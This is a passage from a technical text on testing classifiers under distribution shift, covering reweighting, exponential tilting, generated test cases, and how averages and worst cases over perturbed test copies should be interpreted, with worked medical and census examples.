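Dividing by the sum of the weights means that the tester only needs to know them up to a constant factor.

Suppose a test set has 800 young patients and 200 old ones, and a classifier is right for 90% of the young and 70% of the old, so its accuracy is 86%. To simulate a hospital where half the patients are old, the tester gives each young patient a weight of $0.5/0.8=0.625$ and each old patient a weight of $0.5/0.2=2.5$. The weighted accuracy is 80%.

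The tester can also use the same weights to build an altered test set by resampling. The tester can draw cases with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights, so that 1,000 draws contain about 500 old patients. The tester can instead use rejection sampling, which keeps each case with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight. In the example, this keeps all 200 old patients and about 200 of the 800 young ones. Resampling produces an ordinary dataset that any scoring program can read, but the result varies a little from one draw to the next. Reweighting gives the same result every time and is usually better when the scoring program accepts weights.

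### Changing the class frequencies

The simplest recipe changes how common each class is. If a share $p$ of the test cases are positive and the tester wants a share $q$, the weights are

$$w=\frac{q}{p}\ \text{for positive cases},\qquad w=\frac{1-q}{1-p}\ \text{for negative cases}.$$

The tester can turn the Mount Sinai X-rays, 34.2% of which indicated pneumonia, into a set with the NIH's rate of 1.2% by giving each pneumonia case a weight of about 0.035 and each other case a weight of about 1.5. Suppose a classifier detects 80% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 90% of the other patients. Its accuracy rises from 86.6% to 89.9%, but the share of its alarms that are correct falls from 81% to 9%. Its AUC doesn't change, because AUC compares cases with the disease against cases without it, and all cases within a class have the same weight. A tester who reports only the AUC will therefore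 miss any harm from label shift.

Quantification is the task of estimating how common each class is in a set of unlabelled cases. Quantification researchers routinely test their methods on copies with different class frequencies. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, used their standard method, the artificial-prevalence protocol, on ten tabular datasets. For each of 100 copies, the protocol picks a share of positives $p$ at random between 0 and 1. It then draws $250p$ positive cases, rounded up, and enough negative ones to make 250.

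Every share of positives is equally likely under this protocol. This weighting is a choice, and it can determine which of two classifiers has the higher average. With small datasets, the protocol can also require repeating the same cases many times. The largest of Moreo's ten datasets has 5,473 cases, of which 2.1% are positive, and 30% of the cases go into the test set, so about 34 test cases are positive. A copy with 90% positives needs 225 positive cases, so each of the 34 has to appear six or seven times on average.

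### Mixing two datasets

Moreo simulated covariate shift differently, by mixing cases from two of three labelled review datasets: film reviews by IMDb users, shorter film reviews by professional critics from Rotten Tomatoes, and reviews of businesses from Yelp. Each pairing has a source, which supplied the classifier's training data, and a target. Either dataset in a pair can be the source, so there are six pairings.

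Moreo made 100 test sets of 250 reviews for each pairing. Test set number $i$ contains

$$n_{\text{source}}=\left\lceil 250\left(1-\frac{i-1}{99}\right)\right\rceil$$

reviews from the source, and the rest come from the target. The first set is all source and the last is all target, while number 50 has 127 source reviews and 123 target reviews. Moreo drew each set afresh rather than modifying the previous one. Narasimhamurthy and Kuncheva's 2007 framework mixed artificial data sources in much the same way.

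This design can include kinds of cases that the source lacks, but the tester needs labelled data from the target. It also produces a pure covariate shift only if the same text would get the same label in both datasets, which is an assumption. Moreo counted Yelp reviews with one or two stars as negative and those with four or five as positive, but a film critic might have given a negative rating with the same lukewarm text that a diner wrote for a four-star review.

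The intermediate copies add little information about the accuracy of a fixed classifier. If it gets 90% right on the source and 80% on the target, its expected accuracy on an even mixture is 85%, which can be calculated from those two results alone. Moreo needed the whole sequence to compare methods that estimate accuracy, class frequencies or well-calibrated probabilities from unlabelled cases. The errors of such methods need not change linearly between the source and the target.

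### Exponential tilting

Exponential tilting makes cases more common the higher they score on some chosen feature. For a feature or combination of features $h(x)$ and a strength $\lambda$, the weights are

$$w_i=\frac{e^{\lambda h(x_i)}}{\frac1n\sum_j e^{\lambda h(x_j)}}.$$

The denominator makes the weights average 1. At $\lambda=0$ every case has a weight of 1. A positive $\lambda$ gives more weight to cases with high values of $h$, and a negative $\lambda$ gives more to cases with low values. Raising $h$ by one unit multiplies a case's weight by $e^\lambda$. For a yes-or-no feature, tilting adds $\lambda$ to the log-odds of "yes". Thams and colleagues used this to change the probability of a laboratory test.

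Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, used a tilt to test a system that monitors predictive models after deployment. One of their models used data from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, an American survey of health spending. It predicted a number rather than a class, and gave an interval meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. Prinster and colleagues drew the first 500 test cases as an ordinary sample and later cases with probability proportional to $e^{5h(x)}$, choosing $h$ to imitate a realistic shift.

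If two cases differ by 1 in $h$, a tilt of strength 5 makes one of them 148 times as likely to be drawn as the other. Yet the unadjusted intervals contained the true value more often after the shift than before it. A monitor that tested for any change in the data raised an alarm, even though the predictions had become no less safe. The strength of a tilt measures how much the data change, and the change may do no harm if it increases the share of cases that the model handles well.

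### The smallest change that moves a mean

A tester often knows what the new average should be but not how strong a tilt will produce it. For example, a planner may expect the mean age of patients to rise from 60 to 65. Many sets of weights would achieve this, including some that put all the weight on just two patients. In *Entropic Variable Projection for Model Explainability and Interretability*, Bachoc, Gamboa and colleagues (2018) choose the weights that change the data least.

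They measure the size of the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For weights that average 1, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac1n\sum_i w_i\log w_i,$$

which is 0 when every weight is 1 and grows as the weights become more uneven. The problem is to minimise this subject to $\frac1n\sum_i w_i=1$ and $\frac1n\sum_i w_i x_i=t$, where $x_i$ is the feature and $t$ its new mean. Setting the derivatives of the usual Lagrangian to zero gives $\log w_i=\lambda x_i+\text{constant}$, so the answer is an exponential tilt:

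$$w_i=\frac{e^{\lambda x_i}}{Z(\lambda)},\qquad Z(\lambda)=\frac1n\sum_j e^{\lambda x_j}.$$

Bachoc and colleagues find the $\lambda$ that produces the mean $t$ by minimising $\log Z(\lambda)-\lambda t$. This function is strictly convex, so it has a single minimum that a computer can find quickly.

Suppose a test set has 300 patients with no previous hospital admission, 300 with one and 300 with two. The mean number of previous admissions is 1, and the tester wants it to be 1.5. The solution is $\lambda\approx0.83$, which gives the three groups weights of about 0.35, 0.80 and 1.85.

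These weights also change the averages of other features. If patients with more admissions tend to be older, the mean age in the reweighted copy rises too. Bachoc and colleagues consider this an advantage over raising one feature in every case, which ignores correlations and can create cases unlike any in the data. But it makes the results harder to attribute, because if accuracy falls when the mean number of admissions rises, the cause may be the patients' age. The method can also set several means at once, or change a variance or covariance without changing the means.

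Bachoc and colleagues tried this method on the Adult data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than \$50,000 a year. They trained a logistic regression, an XGBoost model and a random forest on 25,600 people and tested them on 6,400 others. All three made more errors when the mean level of education or the mean number of hours worked per week went up, and the increase in hours raised errors the most. Bachoc and colleagues explain that people who work long hours don't always earn more, which suggests that the task becomes harder for such a population. The result would then be weak evidence of a defect in any one classifier.

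The calculations take little computing time. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, Bachoc and colleagues reweighted 10,000 test images twice for each of 784 pixels, once towards each end of the pixel's range. This took about nine seconds on a laptop.

Comparing features requires a common scale, since adding 5 to a mean age is not comparable to adding 5 to a mean number of years at school. Bachoc and colleagues use the feature's own quantiles. Let $m$ be the original mean, $q_{0.05}$ the value that 5% of the cases lie below, and $q_{0.95}$ the value that 5% lie above. A stress level $\tau$ between −1 and 1 sets the new mean to

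$$t=\begin{cases}m+\tau\,(m-q_{0.05}) & \text{if }\tau\le 0,\\ m+\tau\,(q_{0.95}-m) & \text{if }\tau\ge 0.\end{cases}$$

If the mean age is 40 and the two quantiles are 20 and 65, then $\tau=0.5$ gives a mean age of 52.5 and $\tau=-0.5$ gives 30. Setting $\tau=1$ is a drastic change, because it raises the mean age to 65, near the top of the original range.

### Moving the cases instead

Monteiro and Loubes (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations*, use the same quantile scale but use the Wasserstein distance to measure how much the data change. In the version they use, the distance between two populations is the smallest possible sum of the squared distances that cases move when one population is turned into the other. By this measure, the smallest change that raises a feature's mean by a given amount adds that amount to every case.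 For example, raising the mean age from 40 to 45 makes everyone five years older, and raising the mean brightness of photographs adds the same constant to every pixel.

This method alters inputs, which again raises the question of whether the original labels are still correct. Someone who earns less than \$50,000 at 40 might earn more than that at 45. Monteiro and Loubes acknowledge that they cannot compute accuracy, because the altered cases have no true labels. They instead report how often predictions change, though some of those changes may be correct. Changing age or education in the Adult data changed nearly 10% of predictions, and brightening pictures of clothing changed almost 20%.

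When Monteiro and Loubes compared the two methods on an XGBoost model, the share of predicted high earners rose with the mean age under both. Under the Wasserstein method, the share peaked around middle age, which they consider more realistic. Reweighting generally produced larger effects. One likely reason is that reweighting by age also brings in whatever tends to accompany age, such as marriage and seniority, while the Wasserstein method changes only the age. Reweighting represents a population with more older people, while the Wasserstein method keeps the same people and increases their recorded ages. Only reweighting provides usable labels for estimating accuracy in a new population.

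### Missing cases and heavy weights

Reweighting can't produce cases that are absent from the test set. If the oldest patient is 80, no weights will give a mean age of 85, and Bachoc and colleagues require the new mean to lie strictly between the lowest and highest values observed. Missing combinations of features are harder to notice. A test set may include 80-year-olds and people with kidney disease but no 80-year-old with kidney disease. The tester can still reach the target mean age, but the copy will lack these patients, who would be common in a real older population.

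A second problem arises when the cases exist but are rare. They then need large weights, and the estimate depends on a handful of them. The effective sample size measures this:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

$n_{\text{eff}}$ equals $n$ when all the weights are equal and 1 when one case has all the weight. In the earlier example, with 800 young patients weighted 0.625 each and 200 old ones weighted 2.5 each, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to 1,562.5, so $n_{\text{eff}}=640$. The estimate is about as precise as one from 640 equally weighted cases.

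Now suppose the test set has 995 young patients and only 5 old ones, and the tester again wants half the patients to be old. Each young patient gets a weight of about 0.5 and each old patient a weight of 100. The squared weights sum to about 50,251, so $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 20. Each old patient now determines 10% of the score, so one more error among them would lower the estimated accuracy by 10 percentage points. Resampling doesn't help, because a copy with 10,000 resampled cases would contain each of those five patients about a thousand times, adding no information about old patients.

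The same formula shows that moving a feature's mean to a high quantile greatly reduces the effective share of cases. For a normally distributed feature and a large test set, tilting the mean upwards by $k$ standard deviations leaves an effective share of about $e^{-k^2}$. The top quantile $q_{0.95}$ lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, which gives the following values.

| Stress level $\tau$ | Shift in standard deviations | Effective cases per 1,000 |
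|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.41 | 844 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 508 |
| 0.75 | 1.23 | 218 |
| 1 | 1.645 | 67 |

A curve of accuracy against $\tau$ is therefore least reliable at its ends, where the results tend to look most dramatic. Showing the effective sample size next to each score would help readers.

But a high effective sample size doesn't guarantee a good estimate. Suppose old patients make up 0.1% of the original population. A random test set of 1,000 will contain none of them about 37% of the time. All the weights are then equal and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 1,000, even though the group that should account for half the score is missing. If the tester calculated the weights from known frequencies, they can detect the problem from the average weight, which should be close to 1 but here would be 0.5.

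### Generating the missing cases

When data is sparse, one option is to generate more. A generative model learns the patterns in a dataset and produces artificial cases that resemble the real ones. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023) use such models to test classifiers on tabular data, a method they call 3S Testing.

1. Train a conditional generator on the test set. Given the values of some variables, it produces plausible values for the others, including the label. They used CTGAN, a neural network designed for tables.
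2. Choose the variables whose distribution will shift, and specify the new distribution. With no knowledge of the target, the tester might add a constant to everyone's age. With some knowledge, the tester might specify a mean age of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, or take real ages from the new site.
3. Draw values from the new distribution, and let the generator fill in the remaining variables for each.
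4. Score the classifier on the artificial cases.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for other shifts.

The artificial cases come from an approximation to $Q(X_c)\,P(X_r|X_c)$, where $X_c$ is the set of shifted variables and $X_r$ is the rest. To express uncertainty, the tester trains several generators from different random starting points and repeats the test with each. The estimate is the mean score across these tests, and the interval extends two standard deviations on either side.

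The generator learns only from the real test set, but its copies could still improve on that data because it can use patterns that hold across the whole set. For example, if the link between blood pressure and disease is much the same at every age, the generator can learn it from the many young patients and apply it to the few old ones, whereas reweighting uses only the outcomes of the old patients.

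Van Breugel and colleagues set aside a much larger sample of real data to check the estimates. In one experiment, they shifted one feature at a time by amounts covering its whole range. On the Adult data, 3S Testing's estimates of the classifier's accuracy were off by 2.6 percentage points on average, compared with 15.9 for rejection sampling from the small test set. On the four other datasets, the average error of rejection sampling was between 18.9 and 25.1 points.

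The "true" accuracies in this experiment also came from rejection sampling, applied to the larger sample. Like both estimates, they therefore depend on the assumption that the other variables keep their relation to the shifted one. The experiment shows that 3S Testing can be much more precise when that assumption holds, but not whether real shifts satisfy it.

A test on cancer patients comes closer to that question. Van Breugel and colleagues trained classifiers on American prostate cancer patients to predict death, then estimated the classifiers' accuracy on British patients using only the British distributions of a few features. The table gives the average error of the estimates, in percentage points, for this test and for a similar one with classifiers trained on Covid-19 patients in southern Brazil and patients in the north as the target. Mandoline, unlike 3S Testing, had access to unlabelled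 cases from the target.

| Method | US to UK | South to north Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original test set | 25.8 | 22.6 |
| Rejection sampling | 18.0 | 14.2 |
| Mandoline | 21.5 | 17.8 |
| 3S Testing | 2.3 | 4.5 |

3S Testing also ranked the classifiers correctly in the British test. These are good results, but the British target had been altered. Most patients in the original data survived, and van Breugel and colleagues selected equal numbers of survivors and deaths from both countries, which removed any difference in death rates. The averages also hide some large errors, such as an estimate for a neural network in Brazil that was wrong by 17.8 points. The estimates were poor when van Breugel and colleagues used only one British feature. They attribute this to a false assumption that everything else depends on that feature in the same way in both countries.

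The choice of generator strongly affects the accuracy estimates. In a separate experiment, van Breugel and colleagues used three kinds of generator to estimate a classifier's accuracy for five racial groups. With CTGAN, the errors were between 0.3 and 3 points for four of the groups but 17.6 points for the second largest, which made up 9% of the data. The errors ranged from 16 to 27 points with a normalising flow, another type of generative network, and from 24 to 38 with a third type. On one standard measure of how closely artificial data match real data, where 0 is a perfect match, the flow scored only slightly worse than CTGAN (0.09 against 0.03).

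Ensembles of five or ten generators gave narrower intervals than resampling the real test set did, and those intervals contained the true value more often. But van Breugel and colleagues used a single generator for their other experiments because each added generator requires more computation. For groups with fewer than ten real cases, the intervals spanned 10 to 20 points, and the researchers advise collecting more data. The method brought no improvement when the test set was very large, although it can still help with small groups within such a set.

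Reweighting assumes that the unshifted variables keep their relation to the shifted ones. 3S Testing also assumes that the generator has learned that relation correctly, even where it saw few or no cases. This second assumption matters most for the labels. Labels in a reweighted copy record what happened to real patients, but the generator predicts the labels in a generated copy, so the classifier's score partly measures how well the two models agree. Suppose a drug is safe for younger patients but dangerous for those over 85, and the test set has almost nobody that old. The generator and the classifier may both predict that the drug is safe for the oldest patients, and the classifier will then score well on cases that it would get wrong in a clinic.

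The ensemble may not reveal such an error, because all its generators have the same design and learn from the same test set, so they can all make the same mistake. In that case, a narrow interval shows only that the generators agree. A tester can check the generator where real cases are plentiful by comparing scores on generated and reweighted copies for mild shifts. Agreement there is reassuring, but it doesn't validate the generator in the sparse regions where the tester needs it.

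## What an average over the copies means

Suppose a classifier scores 90% on one perturbed copy and 60% on another. Its average is 75% if the two shifts are equally likely, 87% if the first is nine times as likely as the second, and 63% if the second is nine times as likely as the first. Depending on the weighting, the average can be any figure between 60% and 90%.

Average-case performance, $\bar A_\pi=\sum_{s}\pi(s)A(s)$, is therefore undefined until the tester states the weighting $\pi$. Accuracy is itself an average over cases, which gives $\bar A_\pi$ a simple meaning. Drawing a shift from $\pi$ and then a case from that shift's distribution $P_s$ is the same as drawing a case from the mixture $\sum_s\pi(s)P_s$. Average-case accuracy is therefore ordinary accuracy in one pooled population, such as the patients of all the hospitals that might adopt the classifier. (This doesn't hold for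 AUC, which compares pairs of cases. In a pooled population, some pairs come from two different hospitals.)

If classifier A beats classifier B on every copy, A has the higher average under every weighting. If each wins on at least one copy, some weightings favour A and others favour B.

### Equal weights

A plain mean over the copies is also a weighted average, with equal weights. Over ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, it gives the three kinds of noise 20% of the weight and the four kinds of blur about 27%, and the mildest level of each corruption counts as much as the severest. These weights depend on what the list contains, not on how often cameras produce noisy or blurred pictures. (Dividing by AlexNet's errors, as the mean corruption error does, changes the weights again.)

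Adding near-duplicates to the list can therefore change a ranking. Suppose classifier A gets 60% right on each kind of blur and 70% on every other corruption, while B gets 68% on blur and 66% on the rest. Over the 15 corruptions, four of which are kinds of blur, A leads by 67.3% to 66.5%. If the designers add three more kinds of blur that closely resemble those four, blur makes up 7 of the 18 corruptions, and B leads by 66.8% to 66.1%.

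### Averaging over prevalences

A change in how common a disease is gives a case that can be worked out exactly. Prevalence, $p$, is the share of patients who have the disease. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the classifier identifies as ill, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it identifies as healthy. In a label shift neither changes, because the ill patients look the same as before and so do the healthy ones. Accuracy at prevalence $p$ is then

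$$\mathrm{acc}(p)=p\cdot\text{sensitivity}+(1-p)\cdot\text{specificity}.$$

Let classifier A have a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, and let B have 0.99 and 0.78. B misses fewer ill patients but raises more false alarms. Their accuracies are

$$\mathrm{acc}_A(p)=0.80+0.15p,\qquad \mathrm{acc}_B(p)=0.78+0.21p.$$

The two lines cross at $p=1/3$. A is more accurate below that prevalence and B above it. A would lead by almost two percentage points at the NIH's pneumonia rate of 1.2%, while B would lead by only 0.05 percentage points at Mount Sinai's rate of 34.2%.

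Because both lines are straight, the average over any weighting of prevalences equals the accuracy at the mean prevalence. If all prevalences from 0 to 100% are equally likely, the mean is 50%, and the averages are 0.875 for A and 0.885 for B. In general, this average is

$$\int_0^1 \mathrm{acc}(p)\,dp=\frac{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}}{2},$$

which is known as balanced accuracy. Researchers often report it when one class is much rarer than the other, since always predicting the common class earns only 50%. It may look free of assumptions about prevalence, but it is the average under a weighting that makes prevalences near 90% as likely as prevalences near 2%.

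B has the better average under this weighting but the poorer worst case. Accuracy rises with prevalence for both A and B, so it is lowest when nobody is ill, at 0.80 for A and 0.78 for B. In a screening programme where the prevalence is equally likely to be anything from 1% to 10%, the mean prevalence is 5.5%, and A has the better average as well as the better worst case, with an average accuracy of about 0.808 against 0.792 for B.

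Even "equally likely" is ambiguous when a parameter varies continuously. Suppose the tester knows only that the prevalence lies between 1% and 80%. Spreading the weight evenly over prevalences gives a mean prevalence of 40.5%. Thams and colleagues described changes in laboratory testing by their log-odds, and a tester who did the same for prevalence might spread the weight evenly over the log-odds of disease. This puts more weight on low prevalences, so the mean falls to 26.7% and the ranking reverses, even though the range is the same.

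| Weighting | Mean prevalence | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even over prevalences, 0–100% | 50% | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| Even over prevalences, 1–80% | 40.5% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Even over log-odds, 1–80% | 26.7% | 84.0% | 83.6% |
| Even over prevalences, 1–10% | 5.5% | 80.8% | 79.2% |

### Choosing by expected loss

The main argument for averages comes from decision theory. A buyer has to choose a classifier before knowing which shift will occur. If $\pi$ gives the probabilities of the shifts, the standard rule is to choose the classifier with the lowest expected loss. Under 0–1 loss, this is the classifier with the highest average accuracy, weighted by $\pi$.

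Someone who uses the classifier in many places has a more concrete reason to follow the rule. A firm that supplies 500 clinics can expect its total errors to be close to the average error rate times the number of patients, unless most of the clinics shift in the same direction at once. The classifier with the better average will therefore probably make fewer errors in total.

The rule concerns losses, and some errors cost more than others. Suppose that missing an ill patient is ten times as bad as a false alarm. At the screening programme's mean prevalence of 5.5%, the expected loss per patient, counted in false alarms, is

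$$0.055\times0.05\times10+0.945\times0.20\approx0.217$$

for A and 0.213 for B. B is now the better choice, although A has the higher average accuracy.

### The random, dense shift model

The expected-loss argument takes the weighting as given, but some statisticians have tried to derive one from an assumption about how shifts arise. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, call a shift sparse if it affects only part of the system that generates the data, as a covariate shift does. A dense shift consists of many small changes that affect every part. For example, laboratories that repeat one another's experiments depart from the shared protocol in many small, unintended ways.

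Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2022) introduced this model in *Calibrated inference* to describe small errors in data collection, which they did not consider adversarial. The model builds a shifted distribution $Q$ from the original distribution $P$ as follows.

1. Divide all possible cases, meaning inputs together with their labels, into $m$ cells that are equally probable under $P$.
2. Draw a positive random weight $W_j$ for each cell, independently and from the same distribution, with a mean of 1.
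3. Multiply the probability of each cell by its weight, then divide by the average of all the weights so that the probabilities add up to 1.

One cell might contain older patients with severe symptoms and good outcomes. A weight of 1.1 would make such patients about 10% more common. Because the label helps define each cell, the reweighting changes both $P(X)$ and $P(Y|X)$.

Take any numerical property $f$ of a case, such as the patient's age. Over many random draws of the weights, its mean under $Q$ is centred on its mean under $P$, with variance

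$$\mathrm{Var}\big(E_Q[f]\big)\approx\delta^2\,\mathrm{Var}_P(f),\qquad \delta^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(W)}{m}.$$

If $f$ is 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong, its mean is the accuracy $A$ and its variance is $A(1-A)$. Accuracy under a random, dense shift is therefore centred on $A$, with a variance of about $\delta^2A(1-A)$.

A random shift typically does much less damage than an equally large one aimed at the classifier's weaknesses. Suppose the accuracy is 80% and the weights have a variance of 0.04, so that a typical cell becomes about 20% more or less common. An aimed shift of this size would make every misclassified case 40% more common and every other case 10% less common, which lowers the accuracy to 72%. If the same variance comes from independent weights on 400 cells, most of the changes cancel out, and the accuracy typically moves by only 0.4 points. In general,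 with $m$ cells, the aimed shift changes the accuracy about $\sqrt m$ times as much as a typical random one. Under this model, that difference is the main argument against relying on worst cases, which Jeong and Rothenhäusler think may be too conservative for many real applications.

### Why one number is enough

Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022), in *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference*, ask whether a non-adversarial model other than the one with cells and weights would have led to a different variance formula. They answer with a theorem from *Calibrated inference*. The theorem covers any random perturbation that leaves every event's probability unchanged on average and satisfies two further assumptions. The first is symmetry, meaning that if two events were equally probable before the perturbation, their new probabilities have equal variances. The second is that the perturbation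 hardly changes the probability of very rare events. The variance of the mean of $f$ then has the form $\delta^2\,\mathrm{Var}_P(f)$, with the same $\delta^2$ for every $f$.

A simplified version of the argument shows where the single number comes from. Divide the cases into $K$ equally probable groups. By symmetry, the groups' new probabilities all have the same variance $v$. Unions of two groups also have equal variances, so every pair of groups has the same covariance. The $K$ probabilities must add up to 1, which forces that covariance to be $-v/(K-1)$. An event made up of $j$ groups, with original probability $a=j/K$, then has variance

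$$jv-\frac{j(j-1)v}{K-1}=\frac{K^2v}{K-1}\,a(1-a).$$

The factor in front of $a(1-a)$ is $\delta^2$, and it doesn't depend on the event.

Symmetry is a strong assumption. If patients over 80 and patients scanned on one particular machine are equally numerous, it requires the two shares to vary equally from place to place. The assumption fails if a hospital replaces the machine. Jeong and Rothenhäusler acknowledge that it is strong but point out that it is weaker than the usual assumption of no shift, which is the special case $\delta^2=0$.

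Because the same $\delta^2$ applies to every property, a tester can estimate it without labels from the new site. Suppose two hospitals each have records of 2,000 patients. For each of many roughly uncorrelated characteristics, the tester squares the difference between the hospitals' means and divides by the characteristic's variance. If these values average 0.003, sampling error accounts for $1/2{,}000+1/2{,}000=0.001$ of that, which leaves an estimate of 0.002 for $\delta^2$.

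The uncertainty from the shift adds to the uncertainty from sampling. When accuracy on $n$ test cases serves as a prediction of accuracy at the new site, the variance of the error is about

$$\left(\frac1n+\delta^2\right)A(1-A).$$

With an accuracy of 80%, 2,000 test cases and $\delta^2=0.002$, the standard error is 2.0 points. A far larger test set would lower it only to 1.8 points, because more data from the old hospital don't reduce the differences between the hospitals.

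The formula also applies to comparisons between classifiers. Suppose A's accuracy is 2 points higher than B's, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of the cases. With $\delta^2=0.002$, the difference in accuracy varies between sites with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so B would be more accurate at about 8% of sites.

Under the model, the average accuracy over random, dense shifts equals the accuracy on the unaltered test set, so a tester can estimate it without making perturbed copies. The tester can use the model to estimate how far accuracy will stray from that average.

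### How well the model fits real data

The most detailed evidence comes from replication projects. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) analyses 680 studies at 65 sites, in which social scientists had repeated experiments on 25 hypotheses. For every pair of sites, it uses the full data from one site and only the participants' characteristics from the other to predict the second site's result, with an interval meant to contain that result 95% of the time.

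Intervals that assumed no shift and intervals that corrected for covariate shift both contained the actual result too rarely. Allowing for the worst conditional shift of a given size raised coverage to 95% but made the intervals very wide. The random model implies that the conditional shift should usually be no larger than the visible covariate shift when both are measured on a suitable scale. Jin and colleagues used this to construct intervals that reached 95% coverage in most cases and were much narrower than the worst-case ones.

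These were favourable conditions for the model, because every laboratory was trying to do the same thing. Jin and colleagues limit their conclusions to similar settings and give a counterexample in which one study recruits university students and another recruits only middle-aged people.

The evidence from data collected over time is less direct. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Jeong, Johari and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the model in which the random weights are correlated over time to work out how much weight to give older training data. One task was to predict gender from American school yearbook photographs, training on those from before 1970 and testing on later ones. Retraining the last layer of existing networks with these weights raised average accuracy for 10 of 11 training methods, in one case from 77.5% to 83.1%. On stock market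 volatility, the method beat two simple weighting schemes but only matched the common practice of discounting old data exponentially.

Better predictions of this kind are weak evidence for the model, since many other accounts of change would also favour recent data. Jeong and colleagues apply the model only to what remains after accounting for predictable trends and seasonal patterns.

Two papers from 2026 show more clearly where the model fails. *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (Zhang and Rothenhäusler, 2026) compares differences between datasets with the bell curve the model predicts, which is wider than sampling alone would produce. The curve fitted daily sales of 50 items at ten shops well, but hospital payments in different states only in part. In an American health survey that measures lead in the blood, some pairs of years showed little shift, but the differences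 between widely separated years, such as 1999 and 2017, clearly departed from the curve.

Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, respond with a hybrid model, in which a random, dense shift follows a systematic change in some covariates. They tested methods derived from both models on data from replication studies and the US census. One census task was to use incomes from one state to estimate the share of people in another who earn more than \$50,000. The new methods had smaller errors than standard corrections for covariate shift, but for several states, including California, New York and Tennessee, their 95% intervals still contained the true value too rarely.

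The model thus works best for the differences that remain when people try to keep conditions the same. It gives little support for a plain mean over blurred images or missing columns, because each perturbation changes the data in a particular direction. Most of this evidence also concerns average outcomes rather than classifier accuracy. Accuracy is a mean too, so the formula carries over if the model holds, but a direct test would need one classifier's scores at many sites.

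### Objections and replies

Nobody knows the right weighting for an average, but sometimes the tester needs to know very little about it. To choose between A and B in the prevalence example, the tester only needs to know whether the mean prevalence exceeds one third, and past records may settle that. Records don't help with changes that have never happened before, such as the online retailer's first "buy one, get two free" promotion. Worst-case methods need a judgement as well. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann note that worst-case bounds require background knowledge of how strong the shifts are, whereas an analyst can estimate the strength of random shifts from data. This advantage depends on how well the random model applies. Where it doesn't apply, testers can report the average under several weightings, or the point at which the ranking changes.

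Another objection is that a rare but severe failure barely changes an average. Suppose there are 100 hospitals with 10,000 patients each. A is 90% accurate at every hospital, while B is 91.5% accurate at 99 of them and 20% accurate at the last. B has the better average, at 90.8%, and makes 7,850 fewer errors than A in total, but it makes 7,000 more at the last hospital.

Someone who cares only about the total number of errors should choose B. Errors may do more harm when they are concentrated in one place, for instance because doctors there stop trusting correct alarms too. The expected-loss rule can account for this with a loss that grows faster than the number of errors, but average accuracy can't, because it counts all errors equally. Using such a loss still doesn't settle whether gains for patients at 99 hospitals can justify a failure at the hundredth, which is a question of fairness.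 A tester can at least make the failure visible by reporting quantiles or tail averages alongside the mean.

A third difficulty is that averages depend on what a benchmark happens to contain. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, studied this in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks for language models, using 36 models. Their subject is the mix of questions within a benchmark rather than a set of perturbed copies, but the arithmetic is the same. They sort the questions into $k$ groups that a model handles similarly and compute a measure called Harmony. If group $i$ contains a share $w_i$ of the questions, the model's accuracy on it is $a_i$ and its overall accuracy is $\mu$, then

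$$H=-\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_i p_i\log p_i,\qquad p_i\propto w_i\,e^{-((a_i-\mu)/b)^2},$$

where the $p_i$ add up to 1 and $b$ sets how quickly a group loses influence as its accuracy departs from the overall figure. Harmony is 1 when the groups are equally large and the model does equally well on all of them.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues then removed questions that closely resembled others. Accuracy changed substantially on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark with low Harmony, and much less on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Part of this difference may arise because they removed more questions from benchmarks with lower Harmony. Harmony can also be low when the weighting of the groups doesn't affect the average. If one group holds 90% of the questions and another 10%, and the model is equally accurate on both, every weighting gives the same average, but Harmony is only about 0.47.

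Removing near-duplicates replaces one weighting with another, so the resulting score isn't neutral either. The original weighting may be better if the kinds of question that are common in the test set are also common in use. Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend publishing Harmony next to accuracy. For perturbed copies, a simpler precaution is to fix a weight for each kind of change before listing its variants. If blur had been given a fixed share of the weight, split among all the kinds of blur listed, A would have stayed in the lead in the earlier example despite the three extra blurs.

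## What a worst case over the copies means

Unlike an average, the worst case $\min_{s\in S}A(s)$ doesn't depend on how the copies are weighted, but adding one shift to the set $S$ can lower it drastically. Suppose a classifier scores 85% on each of 20 copies. Adding a copy on which it scores 40% lowers the average by about 2 points and the worst case by 45.

### The worst copy and the worst version

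When the copies alter the inputs, every test case exists in several versions, and "worst-case accuracy" can mean either the lowest score on a whole copy or the share of cases that the classifier gets right in every version. Let $c_{ik}$ be 1 if the classifier is right about case $i$ as it appears in copy $k$, and 0 if it is wrong. With $n$ cases and $K$ copies,

$$\text{worst-copy}=\min_k\ \frac1n\sum_i c_{ik},\qquad \text{worst-version}=\frac1n\sum_i\ \min_k c_{ik}.$$

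Worst-version performance is never higher than accuracy on the worst copy. For any case $i$ and any copy $k$, $\min_j c_{ij}\le c_{ik}$, because the minimum of a set can't exceed any member of the set. Averaging over the cases shows that worst-version performance is at most the accuracy on copy $k$. This holds for every $k$, including the worst copy.

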